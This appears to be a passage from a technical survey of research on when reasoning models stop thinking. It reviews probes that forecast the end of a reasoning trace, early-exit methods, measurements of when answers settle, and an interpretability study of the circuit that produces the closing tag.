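| Gemma 4 E4B | −11 | −3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −16 | −5 | −1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −49 | −10 | −8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −30 | −14 | −21 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | −21 | −9 | 0 |

Thinking raised accuracy by 31 to 50 points in mathematics and science but by only 3 to 8 points on factual questions, so stopping early could do less harm on factual questions. This is why the probes may appear to have worked best on the subjects furthest from their training data. For Qwen3.5-4B, the method gave 31% accuracy in mathematics and science, lower than the 47% the model achieved without thinking at all.

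New subjects can't fully explain the failure, because three of the five datasets in the mathematics and science group are mathematics, and one of them, MATH-500, comes from the same source as the training problems. The results also vary widely between models, even though each had its own probe. Nguyen and colleagues built their own training labels, so some of the failure may come from differences between their version and the original.

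In the two models Nguyen and colleagues examined more closely, most of the method's failures came from stopping too early. We would expect this if the probes' scores were too high for the threshold, but it could also happen if the scores no longer ranked cases reliably. Since the researchers tested only one setting, we can't tell whether a more cautious threshold would have been enough.

A second trained method had similar trouble. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a larger probe to detect when a model's final answer has appeared in the trace. They did not calibrate a threshold on sample data, because it might not carry over to other data. Instead, they stopped the trace when most of the latest ten predictions were "yes". In their own tests, this shortened traces by 14% to 55% on average. Although it avoids calibration, the method did poorly when Nguyen and colleagues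 retrained the probe for R1-Qwen3-8B. The model's accuracy in mathematics and science was 29% with the probe, compared with 77% with full thinking.

### Answer entropy

Two other tasks from the testbed of Ivanova and colleagues show how much transfer depends on what a predictor has to estimate. One is to forecast how undecided Qwen3-32B is partway through a multiple-choice question. The researchers interrupted the trace at the end of a sentence, added "So, the answer is:", and recorded the probability of each option. They then calculated the entropy of these probabilities:

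$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

$H$ is zero if the model is certain of one option and about 1.39 if four options are equally likely. The predictor estimates $H$ from the trace up to that sentence.

Ivanova and colleagues scored the estimates with $R^2$, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values. Always predicting the mean of the test data scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0. On questions like those used for training, mostly graduate-level science, attention probes scored 0.42 and a GPT-5.2 monitor without examples scored 0.25. On four other datasets, the median score was −0.88 for the attention probes and −1.64 for the monitor.

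These scores look disastrous, but the predictors may still have been ranking the prefixes fairly well. The average entropy was 0.45 on a set of logic puzzles and only 0.03 on RACE, a reading-comprehension test where the model was nearly always certain. Suppose that the true values on some dataset have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a probe's estimates are perfect except that each is 0.2 too high. Then

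$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.2^2}{0.1^2} = -3$$

The same error on a dataset with a standard deviation of 0.4 would give 0.75. Ivanova and colleagues also think a shift of scale is the likely explanation, and suggest that methods should learn relative rather than absolute confidence. Computing a rank correlation on each new dataset would be a simple way to check this.

### Longer or shorter than usual

The other task is relative from the start. The predictor gets a question and a complete trace, and must judge whether the trace is longer or shorter than Qwen's average for that question. Ivanova and colleagues ran each question 200 times and used only traces whose length was at least one standard deviation from that average.

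A trace of 2,000 words may be long for an easy question and short for a hard one. The researchers matched long and short traces by absolute length, leaving an average gap of about 2.5%, so a predictor can't do well by measuring length alone. It has to estimate how much thinking the question normally takes, or detect signs such as repeated checking.

LLM monitors generally did better than linear probes and word-frequency classifiers on this task, and an attention probe trained on mathematics was about as good as the strong monitors. The reverse was true for predicting whether thinking would end soon, which depends more on Qwen's habits. The relative task mostly requires judging how hard a chemistry question is, which GPT-5.2 can probably do without having studied Qwen's traces. However, this task doesn't involve forecasting, since the trace is already complete.

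### New models

When researchers report that a forecasting method works on several models, they have usually trained a new predictor for each one. Merzouk and colleagues did so when they extended their method to Qwen3-32B. *OUTLETS* (2026), another method for predicting output length, uses the same prompts for every model but takes its training labels from new responses by each one. Nagle and colleagues build each probe from a copy of the model's own last layer. Such results show that the training procedure works on other models, but not that a predictor trained on one model works on another.

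A probe trained on one model can't simply be used on another, because the activation vectors may differ in size, and even if the sizes match, the same position in the vector may not carry the same information. Predictors that use only the text don't have this problem. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) uses a text classifier to label each step of a trace by type. It stops the model when steps that verify or conclude begin to outweigh those that restate the problem or recall definitions. The same four types of step worked across six open-weight models, cutting tokens by 20% to 50% at similar accuracy on standard tests. Harder mathematics problems needed a more cautious threshold, so the balance between step types seems to carry over to new problems better than the threshold does.

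Models can differ greatly in how many tokens they use on the same problems. On the mathematics problems of *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of token use, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4,100 tokens and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 87,900. A length predictor trained on one of these models would not work on the other without rescaling.

Rescaling may not be enough, either, because token use doesn't rise with difficulty in the same way for every model. *OckBench* found that GPT-5.2 used more tokens on harder problems, while Gemini 3 Pro used about 20,000 on nearly all of them, with a jump only on the very hardest. A predictor that had learned from GPT-5.2 that harder problems take longer would be little help in ranking most of Gemini's traces by length. This could be true even if difficulty probes ranked the problems almost identically for both models, as they did for four models in *Easy to Solve, Hard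 to Break?*.

Frontier models are especially hard to test because outside researchers have no access to their activations and often see only summaries of their traces. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that counts of thinking tokens were available for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for the Claude models. On three artificial tasks, the number of thinking tokens GPT-5.2 used grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, so it should be predictable when the question shows that size.

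Outsiders could use such counts to test whether a forecast made from the question alone, and developed on an open-weight model, also works on a frontier model. No one seems to have published such a test as of late 2026. Forecasts that use a partial trace or activations would require cooperation from the companies that run the models.

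## The gap between settling on an answer and stopping

The obvious explanation for why a reasoning model stops thinking is that it has found its answer. If so, the closing tag should come soon after the answer does, and detecting the answer would be enough to forecast the stop. The ice-cream trace, in which Qwen3-32B had its answer and then checked it 13 times, suggests otherwise. To find out whether that trace is typical, we have to decide when a model "has" an answer. Researchers have measured four different events:

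- A probe can read the answer from the activations.
- Forced answering returns it, so the model would give this answer if we cut the trace short.
- The answer is settled, so forced answering returns it now and at every later point.
- The model states the answer in the trace.

A problem from Liu and Wang illustrates forced answering. Marilyn's record sold ten times as many copies as Harald's, and together they sold 88,000. How many did Harald sell? The model answered 1,000 when it was cut off after its opening sentence, and 8,800 when it was cut off after setting up the equation $11H = 88{,}000$. It answered 8,000 at every cutoff after it had done the division, but when allowed to continue, it wrote five more sentences, beginning with "Wait, let me double-check that."

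In this trace, the model stated its answer just as the answer settled, but the two events can be thousands of tokens apart. We can tell that an answer has settled only once the trace is complete, because the model might still change it before then.

### Answers that a probe can read early

*Reasoning Theater* (March 2026) tested three ways of predicting the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from a prefix of the reasoning trace: an attention probe, forced answering and an LLM monitor. The probe's 88% accuracy for R1, mentioned earlier, was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall. That figure is an average over all positions in the trace, so the probe must often have been right near the start.

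One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option a probability above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. The paper calls such reasoning performative.

On the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. To measure the contrast with easier questions, the paper takes the difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy over the trace. For R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast was weaker. Among the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, the probe's average accuracy on MMLU rose from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion, presumably because smaller models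 know fewer of the answers in advance.

The monitor's instructions partly explain the gap between it and the probe. The monitor was instructed not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" unless the text leaned towards an option, whereas the probe always had to pick one of the four options. A monitor allowed to answer easy questions itself would probably have predicted many of R1's answers from the start.

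High probe confidence also doesn't mean the answer has settled. On a question about printing part of a list in Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that is right for Python 2. At step 38, R1's reasoning distinguished the two versions and switched to another option, and the probe's prediction switched with it.

In the 215 of 522 MMLU traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a new insight in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. This pattern is much weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction.

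### Where the answer settles

The largest measurement of settled answers is in *Concise-9B* (Lorup, November 2026). Lorup interrupted Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 thinking tokens, made it answer, and found the first point from which every forced answer matched the final one. In half of the traces, this point came within the first 36% of the thinking. The tokens after it made up 54% of all thinking tokens on a set of 1,276 hard problems and 64% on a broader set of 2,275.

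These shares are probably too low, because an answer may settle up to 2,048 tokens before the check that reveals it, and traces under 3,072 tokens had no checks. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, 59% of the thinking came after that answer had settled, and this further thinking did not correct it.

In Lorup's counts, about 540 of the 3,551 traces had no settled answer before the end, but 402 of these were too short to have been checked. In roughly 140 of the remaining 3,149 traces, or about 4%, the last forced answer differed from the final one. Having a settled answer therefore seems close to necessary for stopping, but it is far from sufficient.

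The text of the trace reveals much less. Lorup searched for explicit statements such as "the answer is" and found the point from which they all gave the final answer. Only 30% to 61% of traces, depending on the problems and the model, reached that point before the end, and only 5% to 11% of thinking tokens came after it. The model could usually have given its final answer long before it stated it as a conclusion.

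Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked more closely at how an answer settles. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded $p_i$, the model's confidence in that answer after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence the most:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence tended to jump in a single sentence. On average, the boundary fell nearer the middle of the trace than the end, but its position depended heavily on the model. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

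However, Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which thinking raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, and dropped traces where the model was already right without thinking. The results therefore cannot show what happens when a model ends up wrong or never becomes confident.

To test whether the text after the boundary matters, the researchers changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The model could still read the intact earlier working when the later text was altered, so the test shows only that the later text is mostly unnecessary when the earlier text is sound. The later text can still have an effect,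 since changing half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

Having an answer may even prompt a model to keep thinking. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) trained a language model to describe the activations of Qwen3-1.7B in words. The word "answer" appeared in 58% to 62% of the descriptions taken just before a paragraph that opened with a word of doubt such as "Wait", compared with 22.5% before an ordinary paragraph. In another set of traces, forced answering showed that the model already had the right answer before 42.6% of paragraphs expressing doubt. In 97% of these cases, checking left the answer unchanged.

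### Signals that an answer is right

A model that couldn't tell whether its answer was right would have good reason to keep checking. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations indicate if an intermediate answer is correct. They split reasoning traces into chunks that each ended in an intermediate answer, had another language model label each answer right or wrong, and trained a small probe to predict those labels from the activations at the end of each chunk. Most of the probes had an AUC above 0.7 on the kind of problem they were trained on, and one for a 32-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.9 on AIME problems.

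Some of the signal appeared before the model gave its answer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe was right 79% of the time at the end of a chunk and about 65% a tenth of the way through it. The method did worse on the ordinary chat version of that model, so training on long reasoning may have strengthened the signal.

The probes transferred unevenly between subjects. One trained on grade-school mathematics had an AUC of 0.56 on logic puzzles, barely better than guessing. One trained on logic puzzles ranked answers to AIME problems as well as a probe trained on AIME, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.80, but its probabilities were off by 31 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for the AIME probe. For several of the stopping probes, too, the ranking transferred better than the predicted values.

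Zhang and colleagues used their probe to stop the model once an answer looked right, which cut token use by 24% without reducing accuracy. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but don't use that information efficiently. But as with David's probes, part of the probe's AUC may come from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, which wouldn't help a model decide whether its current answer is better than its previous one.

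### From a signal to an early exit

Early-exit methods use these signals to interrupt a model's thinking. Liu and Wang developed two of the first. Their answer-consistency rule forces an answer after every sentence and stops the model once the same answer comes up a fixed number of times in a row. Learn-to-Stop trains a recurrent network on the model's activations to recognise when the answer settles. Its training labels come from finished traces, so it needs no answer key. The table shows the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and, in brackets, the tokens saved.

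| Test | Full thinking | Answer consistency | Learn-to-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 35.0% | 38.4% (37%) | 38.0% (48%) |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% (18%) | 86.8% (33%) |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% (75%) | 90.0% (17%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% (77%) | 30.3% (18%) |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% (82%) | not tested |

The consistency rule worked on factual questions but failed on hard mathematics. Early in a hard problem, a forced answer is little more than a guess, and one more sentence of reasoning rarely changes it. The rule therefore treats a repeated guess the same as an answer the model has worked out.

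Lorup measured the effect of this confusion by applying the rule to Qwen3.5-9B at intervals of 2,048 tokens. On the hard problems, stopping after three matching answers used 45% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. Stopping where the answer settled would have used 44% and changed no answers, but it requires knowing the final answer in advance. On the broader set, the three-answer rule lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points and used 56% of the tokens, compared with 35% for stopping where the answer settled.

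#### Terminator

Nagle and colleagues designed Terminator to learn from that hindsight. They collected finished traces on mathematics, science and coding problems. Another reasoning model took the final answer from each response, found the passage in the trace that first derived it, and checked that the passage contained it. If the answer first arrived at token $i^*$, they labelled every earlier token as 0 and every token from $i^*$ onwards as 1.

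The researchers lined up 3,200 traces at the token where the answer first arrived and found that the model's average confidence changed sharply there, though the change was hard to see in a single trace. The words "hmm" and "okay" were also more common before the answer, and "another" was more common after it. These patterns suggested a detectable signal, but neither could serve as a stopping rule by itself, so the researchers trained a probe with access to the whole trace so far.

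The probe makes a prediction at every token, and thinking ends when more than half of the last ten predictions are "yes". On MATH-500 problems, this cut Qwen3-8B's average response time from 33 to 14 seconds, even though running the probe slowed generation by about 11%.

Its median error was 7 tokens from the true arrival point. But six false "yes" predictions within ten tokens are enough to end a trace, and the probe has thousands of chances to make them in a long trace. This may partly explain why Terminator did so much worse when Nguyen and colleagues retrained it. Variety in the training data also mattered. When Nagle and colleagues trained the probe on one kind of task, it often stopped late on others. A version trained only on code shortened GPQA traces by just 4%.

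#### Harmless stopping and actual stopping

Terminator predicts when stopping would be harmless rather than when the model will stop. In the ice-cream trace, its correct output changes to "yes" when Qwen first derives 16 and stays "yes" through all 13 checks, whereas a forecast of whether thinking is about to end should stay "no" until the last check. In the test by Ivanova and colleagues, every prefix ends just before a statement of the answer. If the answer had already appeared in every prefix, a perfect Terminator would always output "yes" and have a g-mean² of zero.

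The same applies to the probes in *Reasoning Theater*, which the researchers also used for early exit. The software stopped R1 when the probe's confidence reached 95% and returned the probe's prediction as the answer. This works only for questions with a fixed set of options. For R1, early exit saved 68% of tokens on MMLU while keeping 97% of the original accuracy, and 33% on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy. For gpt-oss-120b, it saved 61% of tokens on MMLU while keeping 95% of the accuracy, and 26% on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 98%.

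Without any training on GPQA questions, the probes predicted the final answer to them 68% of the time for R1 and 51% for gpt-oss, averaged over positions. Further training on about 20 GPQA questions barely improved accuracy. Accuracy may be lower than the 88% on MMLU because the models have no answer for the probes to detect until late in the trace on harder questions, and not because the probes transferred badly.

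### What the later thinking is worth

When Nagle and colleagues cut traces off at various points, accuracy stopped rising once the final answer had first appeared. This is weak evidence that the rest of the thinking is wasted, because the method makes the result likely. The researchers chose each cut-off point because the model had just derived the answer it would eventually give, so a model stopped there will usually give the same answer. A rule that runs during generation can't use the final answer to choose where to stop, because the model hasn't given it yet.

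Vitenko avoided this problem by choosing the stopping point without hindsight. Qwen3-1.7B thought about each of 387 questions until four forced answers in a row agreed, typically after about 540 tokens. Vitenko calls such an answer settled, although the model might still have changed it. From exactly the same text, the experiment then continued in several ways:

| After four matching answers | Accuracy | Further thinking tokens |
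|---|---|---|
| Return that answer | 39.5% | 0 |
| Close the thinking and let the model write its answer | 49.4% | 0 |
| Keep thinking normally | 53.2% | 2,388 |
| Keep thinking, with steering against doubt | 53.0% | 588 |

Returning the matching answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points compared with normal thinking, and closing the thinking lowered it by 3.9, so some of the later thinking was useful. The gap of almost 10 points between the two also points to a weakness of forced answering, which makes the model give a bare answer immediately. A model that closes its thinking can still work through the problem in the response. Some of the matching answers were evidently hasty guesses that a little more writing would have corrected.

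The 3.9-point loss is less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 7.3. The loss was 7.1 points on questions where the matching answer was wrong, as we would expect if the later thinking was correcting mistakes. Vitenko picked questions that this small model often failed, so the loss might be smaller for a stronger model or on easier questions.

Most of the later thinking still seems unnecessary. The steered runs used 75% fewer further tokens with about the same accuracy, although the interval for the difference in accuracy runs from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 2.7. In a separate set of 1,000 traces on math problems, the forced answer changed from wrong to right in only 1.8% of the episodes of doubt. It stayed right in another 41% and stayed wrong in most of the rest.

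Picking out the useful 1.8% of checks in advance is difficult. A probe on the activations just before each check distinguished the useful ones from those that left a right answer unchanged, with an AUC of 0.75. If the probe's scores for the two groups follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that kept 80% of the useful checks would also keep about 45% of the redundant ones. *Reasoning Theater* points out that continuing to think while confident can be rational if accuracy is all that counts. Training that rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize length does not discourage a check that helps about one time in fifty.

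### How much an ideal rule could save

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, October 2026) estimates the most that any stopping rule could achieve. The researchers ran six open-weight models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and coding, with 16 traces per question. They cut each trace roughly every 256 tokens and generated 16 answers from each cut. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after the point where accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.03 percentage points below the peak.

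They then calculated the best results that three kinds of rule could achieve if given the model's accuracy at every cut in advance. With full thinking, the model's accuracy was 72.3%.

| Ideal rule | Tokens needed to match full thinking | Highest accuracy at any budget |
|---|---|---|
| Choose no thinking or full thinking for each question | 71.4% | 73% |
| Set one token limit for each question | 35.0% | 76% |
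| Choose a stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | 81% |

The difference between 35.0% and 14.2% comes from variation among traces of the same question. The share of tokens after the peak differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two such traces. A rule based only on the question can't adapt to this variation, no matter how accurately it estimates difficulty.

The figure of 14.2% is so low partly because the ideal rule skips thinking on questions that don't need it. The models got 36% of questions right without thinking, which is about half their accuracy with full thinking. The rule also skips thinking on questions that a model will never solve, and it can make up for right answers lost on some traces by stopping others at a right answer that the model would later have abandoned.

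This last advantage is partly luck. Suppose a model wavers between two options on a multiple-choice question and ends on the wrong one. The ideal rule stops it when it favoured the right one, and the study counts the later change as harm from overthinking. If the model ends on the right option, the rule still gets the question right despite the earlier wavering. This may help explain why the fall from the peak was 17 points on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice, but under 2 points on MATH-500.

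Noise in the measurements also inflates the estimated fall from peak accuracy. If a trace had a constant accuracy of 50% and the researchers measured it at 30 cuts with 16 answers each, the highest measurement would be about 75% on average. Further thinking would then appear to lower accuracy by 25 percentage points when it had no effect. When Guan and colleagues varied the number of answers per cut, the average fall from the peak was 11.07 points with 4 answers and 9.03 with 16, so using more answers would probably lower it further.

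Lorup's estimate of 35% to 44% of the tokens is a more realistic target for a rule that stops individual traces, although it comes from a single model. The estimate assumes that stopping early must not change the model's answer, whether right or wrong, so lucky guesses can't inflate it. No published rule has reached either ideal. Guan and colleagues adapted three existing methods to their test, one of each kind, with ThinkBrake as the method for stopping individual traces. All three fell short of the corresponding ideal.

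## What makes the model write the closing tag

A model rarely stops thinking before its answer has settled, but it usually continues long afterwards, so something other than having the answer must trigger the closing tag. Several groups have tracked the tag's logit over the trace to see when it rises.

### The tag's rank

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SyncThink*, worked with three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. At each token, they sorted the whole vocabulary by logit and recorded the closing tag's place in the list, its rank. They divide the rank's path into four phases:

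- While the model restates the problem, the tag falls below 10,000th place.
- As the model finds an approach, the tag climbs to about 1,000th.
- During the main reasoning, the tag moves between about 100th and 1,000th. It climbs when the model finishes a step and falls when the model starts checking or backtracking.
- As the model concludes, the tag climbs steadily to first place.

Li and colleagues treat the rank as a gauge of whether the model has reasoned enough, but one of their own results counts against this. On BIG-Bench Hard, cutting a trace short after about 60% of its length barely reduced accuracy, so the model could already answer by then. Yet the tag's median rank had hardly changed and was still around 1,000.

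Their stopping rule doesn't wait for the tag to reach first place. At token $t$, the software inserts the closing tag if

$$\text{rank} \le t\,e^{-0.8H}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the next token. At token 1,000, the rule accepts any rank up to about 920 if $H$ is 0.1, and up to about 200 if $H$ is 2. Since the rank is already between 100 and 1,000 during the main reasoning, the rule will probably stop most traces somewhere around this point, whatever the model has worked out. It therefore acts partly as a time limit.

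The table shows how the rule changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with full thinking.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | GPQA | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | −0.1 | −2.1 | −2.8 | +8.1 | 69% |
| Qwen, 14B | −0.3 | −3.6 | −1.4 | +3.5 | 55% |
| Llama, 8B | −0.2 | −2.8 | −5.7 | +9.6 | 63% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, but only because a gain on GPQA made up for losses on everything else. With full thinking, the Llama model scored 24.2% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its responses there averaged almost 6,000 tokens with a cap of 8,192, so many of them probably never reached an answer. A plain token limit might have helped those responses just as much. Li and colleagues compared their rule with cutting traces at a fixed fraction of their length, but not with cutting them at a fixed number of tokens.

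### A gradual climb or a sudden jump

*The Termination Circuit*, a 2026 LessWrong post, found a different pattern when it measured the gap between the closing tag's logit and the highest competing logit in Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K. The tag's logit stayed far below the highest competitor even after the model had begun to give the right answer when forced to answer. It then rose above the competitor in a single step at the final answer sentence, which is the jump mentioned earlier.

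The two pictures can both be right, because rank counts how many tokens have a higher logit than the tag, while the margin measures how far the top token's logit is above the tag's. Suppose the logits of 150,000 tokens follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and one leading token, perhaps the next digit in a calculation, has a logit of 20. The table shows what happens as the tag's logit rises, at a temperature of 1.

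| Tag's logit | Tag's rank | Margin behind the leader | Stopping probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 10,000 | 17.0 | 1 in 24 million |
| 5.0 | 1,000 | 15.0 | 1 in 3 million |
| 6.4 | 100 | 13.6 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 20.0 | tied for first | 0 | 1 in 2 |

When the closing tag moves from 10,000th to 100th place, its logit rises by only 3.4, and the model is still practically certain to continue. This change looks large on a chart of ranks. A chart of margins would show little movement until the tag passes 100th place, because most of the logit gap lies between there and first place.

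Results also depend on where in the text researchers measure. Li and colleagues recorded the closing tag's rank at every token, including the middle of sentences, where the tag would make no sense. Liu and Wang looked at sentence ends and often found the tag among the ten most likely tokens. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that position also greatly affects the word "Wait" in a 32-billion-parameter model, where its average probability was 15.4% after paragraph breaks, 2.15% after full stops and 0.03% over all positions.

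Some of the best evidence for a late jump comes from ThinkBrake, the early-exit method of Song and colleagues. At each sentence end, it compares the tag with the likeliest other token and stops the model if

$$\log\frac{p(\text{likeliest other token})}{p(\text{closing tag})} \le 0.1$$

The closing tag must therefore be at least 90% as likely as the most likely other token. For Qwen3-32B, stopping the first time this happened saved only 8% of the thinking tokens on average across six math and science tests, so the tag apparently seldom reached this threshold until late in the trace. Some other models reached it earlier, and the saving was 31% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces.

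Song and colleagues also tried a version that used the plain difference between the two probabilities. On the 2024 AIME, this lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 77% to 35%, while the version with the logarithm lowered it to 64%. A plain difference can be small just because the probability is spread across many continuations. If the leading token has a probability of 6% and the tag has 0.1%, the difference is under 6 percentage points, but the leading token is still 60 times as likely.

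*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar jump in a model that reasons by passing vectors to itself instead of writing words. The model stops when its latest vector is similar enough to the one for the closing tag. In preliminary checks, the similarity typically stayed below 0.2 on a scale that goes up to 1, then rose sharply near the final answer.

### Where the tag's logit comes from

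The author of *The Termination Circuit* next asked which parts of Qwen3-1.7B produce the jump. The first method was attribution, which divides a logit into contributions from each part of the network. This works because the components' outputs add up in the residual stream. If $o_c$ is the output of component $c$ and $u$ is the set of weights that turns the final vector into the closing tag's logit, then, holding the last rescaling step fixed,

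$$z_{\text{closing tag}} = \sum_c u \cdot o_c$$

When the model wrote the closing tag, one MLP in layer 27 of 28 supplied about 40% of the tag's logit. The top eight components, most of them MLPs near the end of the network, supplied 71%. Attention heads contributed very little. The author named these late MLPs and the layers that feed them the termination circuit.

Attribution counts only what each component adds directly to the logit, so it understates the role of attention. If the late MLPs respond to an answer that the model wrote several tokens earlier, attention must have brought that information to the current position. A component that raised every token's logit equally would also get a large share of the tag's logit without making the tag more likely. Dividing up the margin instead of the logit would avoid this.

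### A spliced-in answer

The post's most informative experiment changed the text without changing the network. The author took the sentence that finally gives the answer in a trace, such as "So the final answer is 723", and inserted it in the middle of the thinking, after the point from which forced answering always returned the right answer. The author then checked whether the closing tag had become the most likely next token, and repeated the test with other sentences and an earlier insertion point.

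| Inserted sentence | Traces in which the closing tag came first |
|---|---|
| The model's own correct answer | 94% |
| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| The model's own answer, inserted before it could reliably give it | 16% |
| A random sentence that states no answer | 0% |

So neither an answer-like sentence nor the right number at the wrong time was enough to make the model stop. The author concludes that the circuit verifies answers, triggering the tag when the model has just stated an answer that matches the one it has computed internally. On this account, the model overthinks because nothing makes it state its answer early, so it can have the answer for hundreds of tokens without writing the sentence that would end the thinking.

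The match might be with text the model has already written rather than with anything internal. By the time a model can reliably answer a GSM8K problem, it has often already written the number at the end of a calculation. A sentence with a different number would then contradict that line, and a model that has learned to correct mistakes would be likely to continue with "Wait". The test could separate these explanations if it used only traces where the model could give the answer but had not yet written it.

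Harder problems also don't fit a simple matching rule, because stating a matching answer isn't always enough to trigger the closing tag. Qwen3-32B kept checking its answer to the ice-cream problem after stating it many times, and half of Ivanova and colleagues' test prefixes are false endings of this kind. Perhaps only a formal closing sentence triggers the tag, or perhaps larger models require more than a match.

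### Removing and transplanting parts of the network

Splicing shows which text makes the model stop, but not whether the late MLPs are responsible. Ablation can test this by disabling a component and observing what changes. Disabling the top four MLPs at sentence boundaries made the model unable to stop. Its reasoning stayed coherent, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, barely changed.

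This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the author chose these MLPs for their large contributions to the tag's logit. The small change in perplexity is weak evidence that nothing else broke, because perplexity averages over all tokens. If one token in twenty is a sentence boundary, a substantial drop of 0.5 in average log-probability at the boundaries would raise overall perplexity by only 2.5%.

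The measured effect of disabling a component depends heavily on how researchers disable it. They can replace its output with zeros or with its average over many texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeros also remove the constant part of the output, which the rest of the network may rely on whatever the text. It therefore treats a large effect from zeros only as evidence that the model needs the component's output as a whole, including the constant part.

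A model can also fail to stop because it never gets to an answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), disabling selected attention heads left a model writing text that resembled reasoning but never reached the words "The answer is". Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads preserved the structure of the reasoning more often. A similar comparison with four other late MLPs would make the ablation in *The Termination Circuit* much more convincing.

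The last method, patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. The author recorded the model's internal state at the true stopping point and copied it into an earlier sentence boundary in the same trace. The decision to stop transferred in about 99% of cases. So the activations at the stopping point differ from those at earlier boundaries in a way that leads the model to stop, even without the rest of the trace.

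Patching the whole final vector would always transfer the decision, in any network, because the logits are computed from that vector. Patching is more informative when it works with an early layer or a small part of the state, because that narrows down where the network makes the decision.

#### How far to trust the circuit

*The Termination Circuit* is a short forum report without sample sizes or error margins, and most of its detail comes from one small model on easy problems. It also reports the same kind of late circuit, at a similar relative depth, in Qwen3-8B and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter Magistral-Small, both tested on MATH-500, a harder problem set.

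The post also gives two figures for when the model settles on its final answer. The summary puts this point about halfway through the trace, while the main text puts it about 30% of the way through. The point matters for the splicing test because the sentence usually triggered the closing tag only when inserted after it.

The splicing result is the strongest part of the study, because changing one number had such a large effect and the explanation doesn't depend on which layers the author picked. If the result holds more widely, it would explain why probes can predict the end of thinking a sentence or two ahead, while forecasts from the middle of a trace are poor. Forecasting the tag far in advance would require predicting when the model will write its concluding sentence, and that may not be determined yet.

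### Searching for shorter traces

Huang and colleagues argue that reasoning models "implicitly know" when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides this. Sampling picks one token at a time, so they searched for traces that are likely as a whole. They score the first $k$ tokens of a trace by their average log-probability:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(y_i \mid \text{question and earlier tokens})$$

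The search keeps several unfinished traces at once. With four, it works like this:

1. Extend each trace with each of its eight likeliest next tokens, which gives 32 candidates.
2. If a candidate ends in the closing tag, accept it as finished and let the model write its answer.
3. Otherwise, keep the four candidates with the highest $\Phi$ and repeat.

The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, on 100 problems from MATH-500.

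| Method | Accuracy | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,126 |
| Search that keeps candidates by their last token's probability | 79% | 1,712 |
| Search that keeps candidates by $\Phi$ | 92% | 2,213 |

Ranking whole traces thus found shorter ones that were more often correct, although the gain was eight problems. When the closing tag was among the eight most likely tokens on one of these traces, it usually ranked first, so requiring it to be in the top four changed almost nothing. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is confident about ending a good trace.

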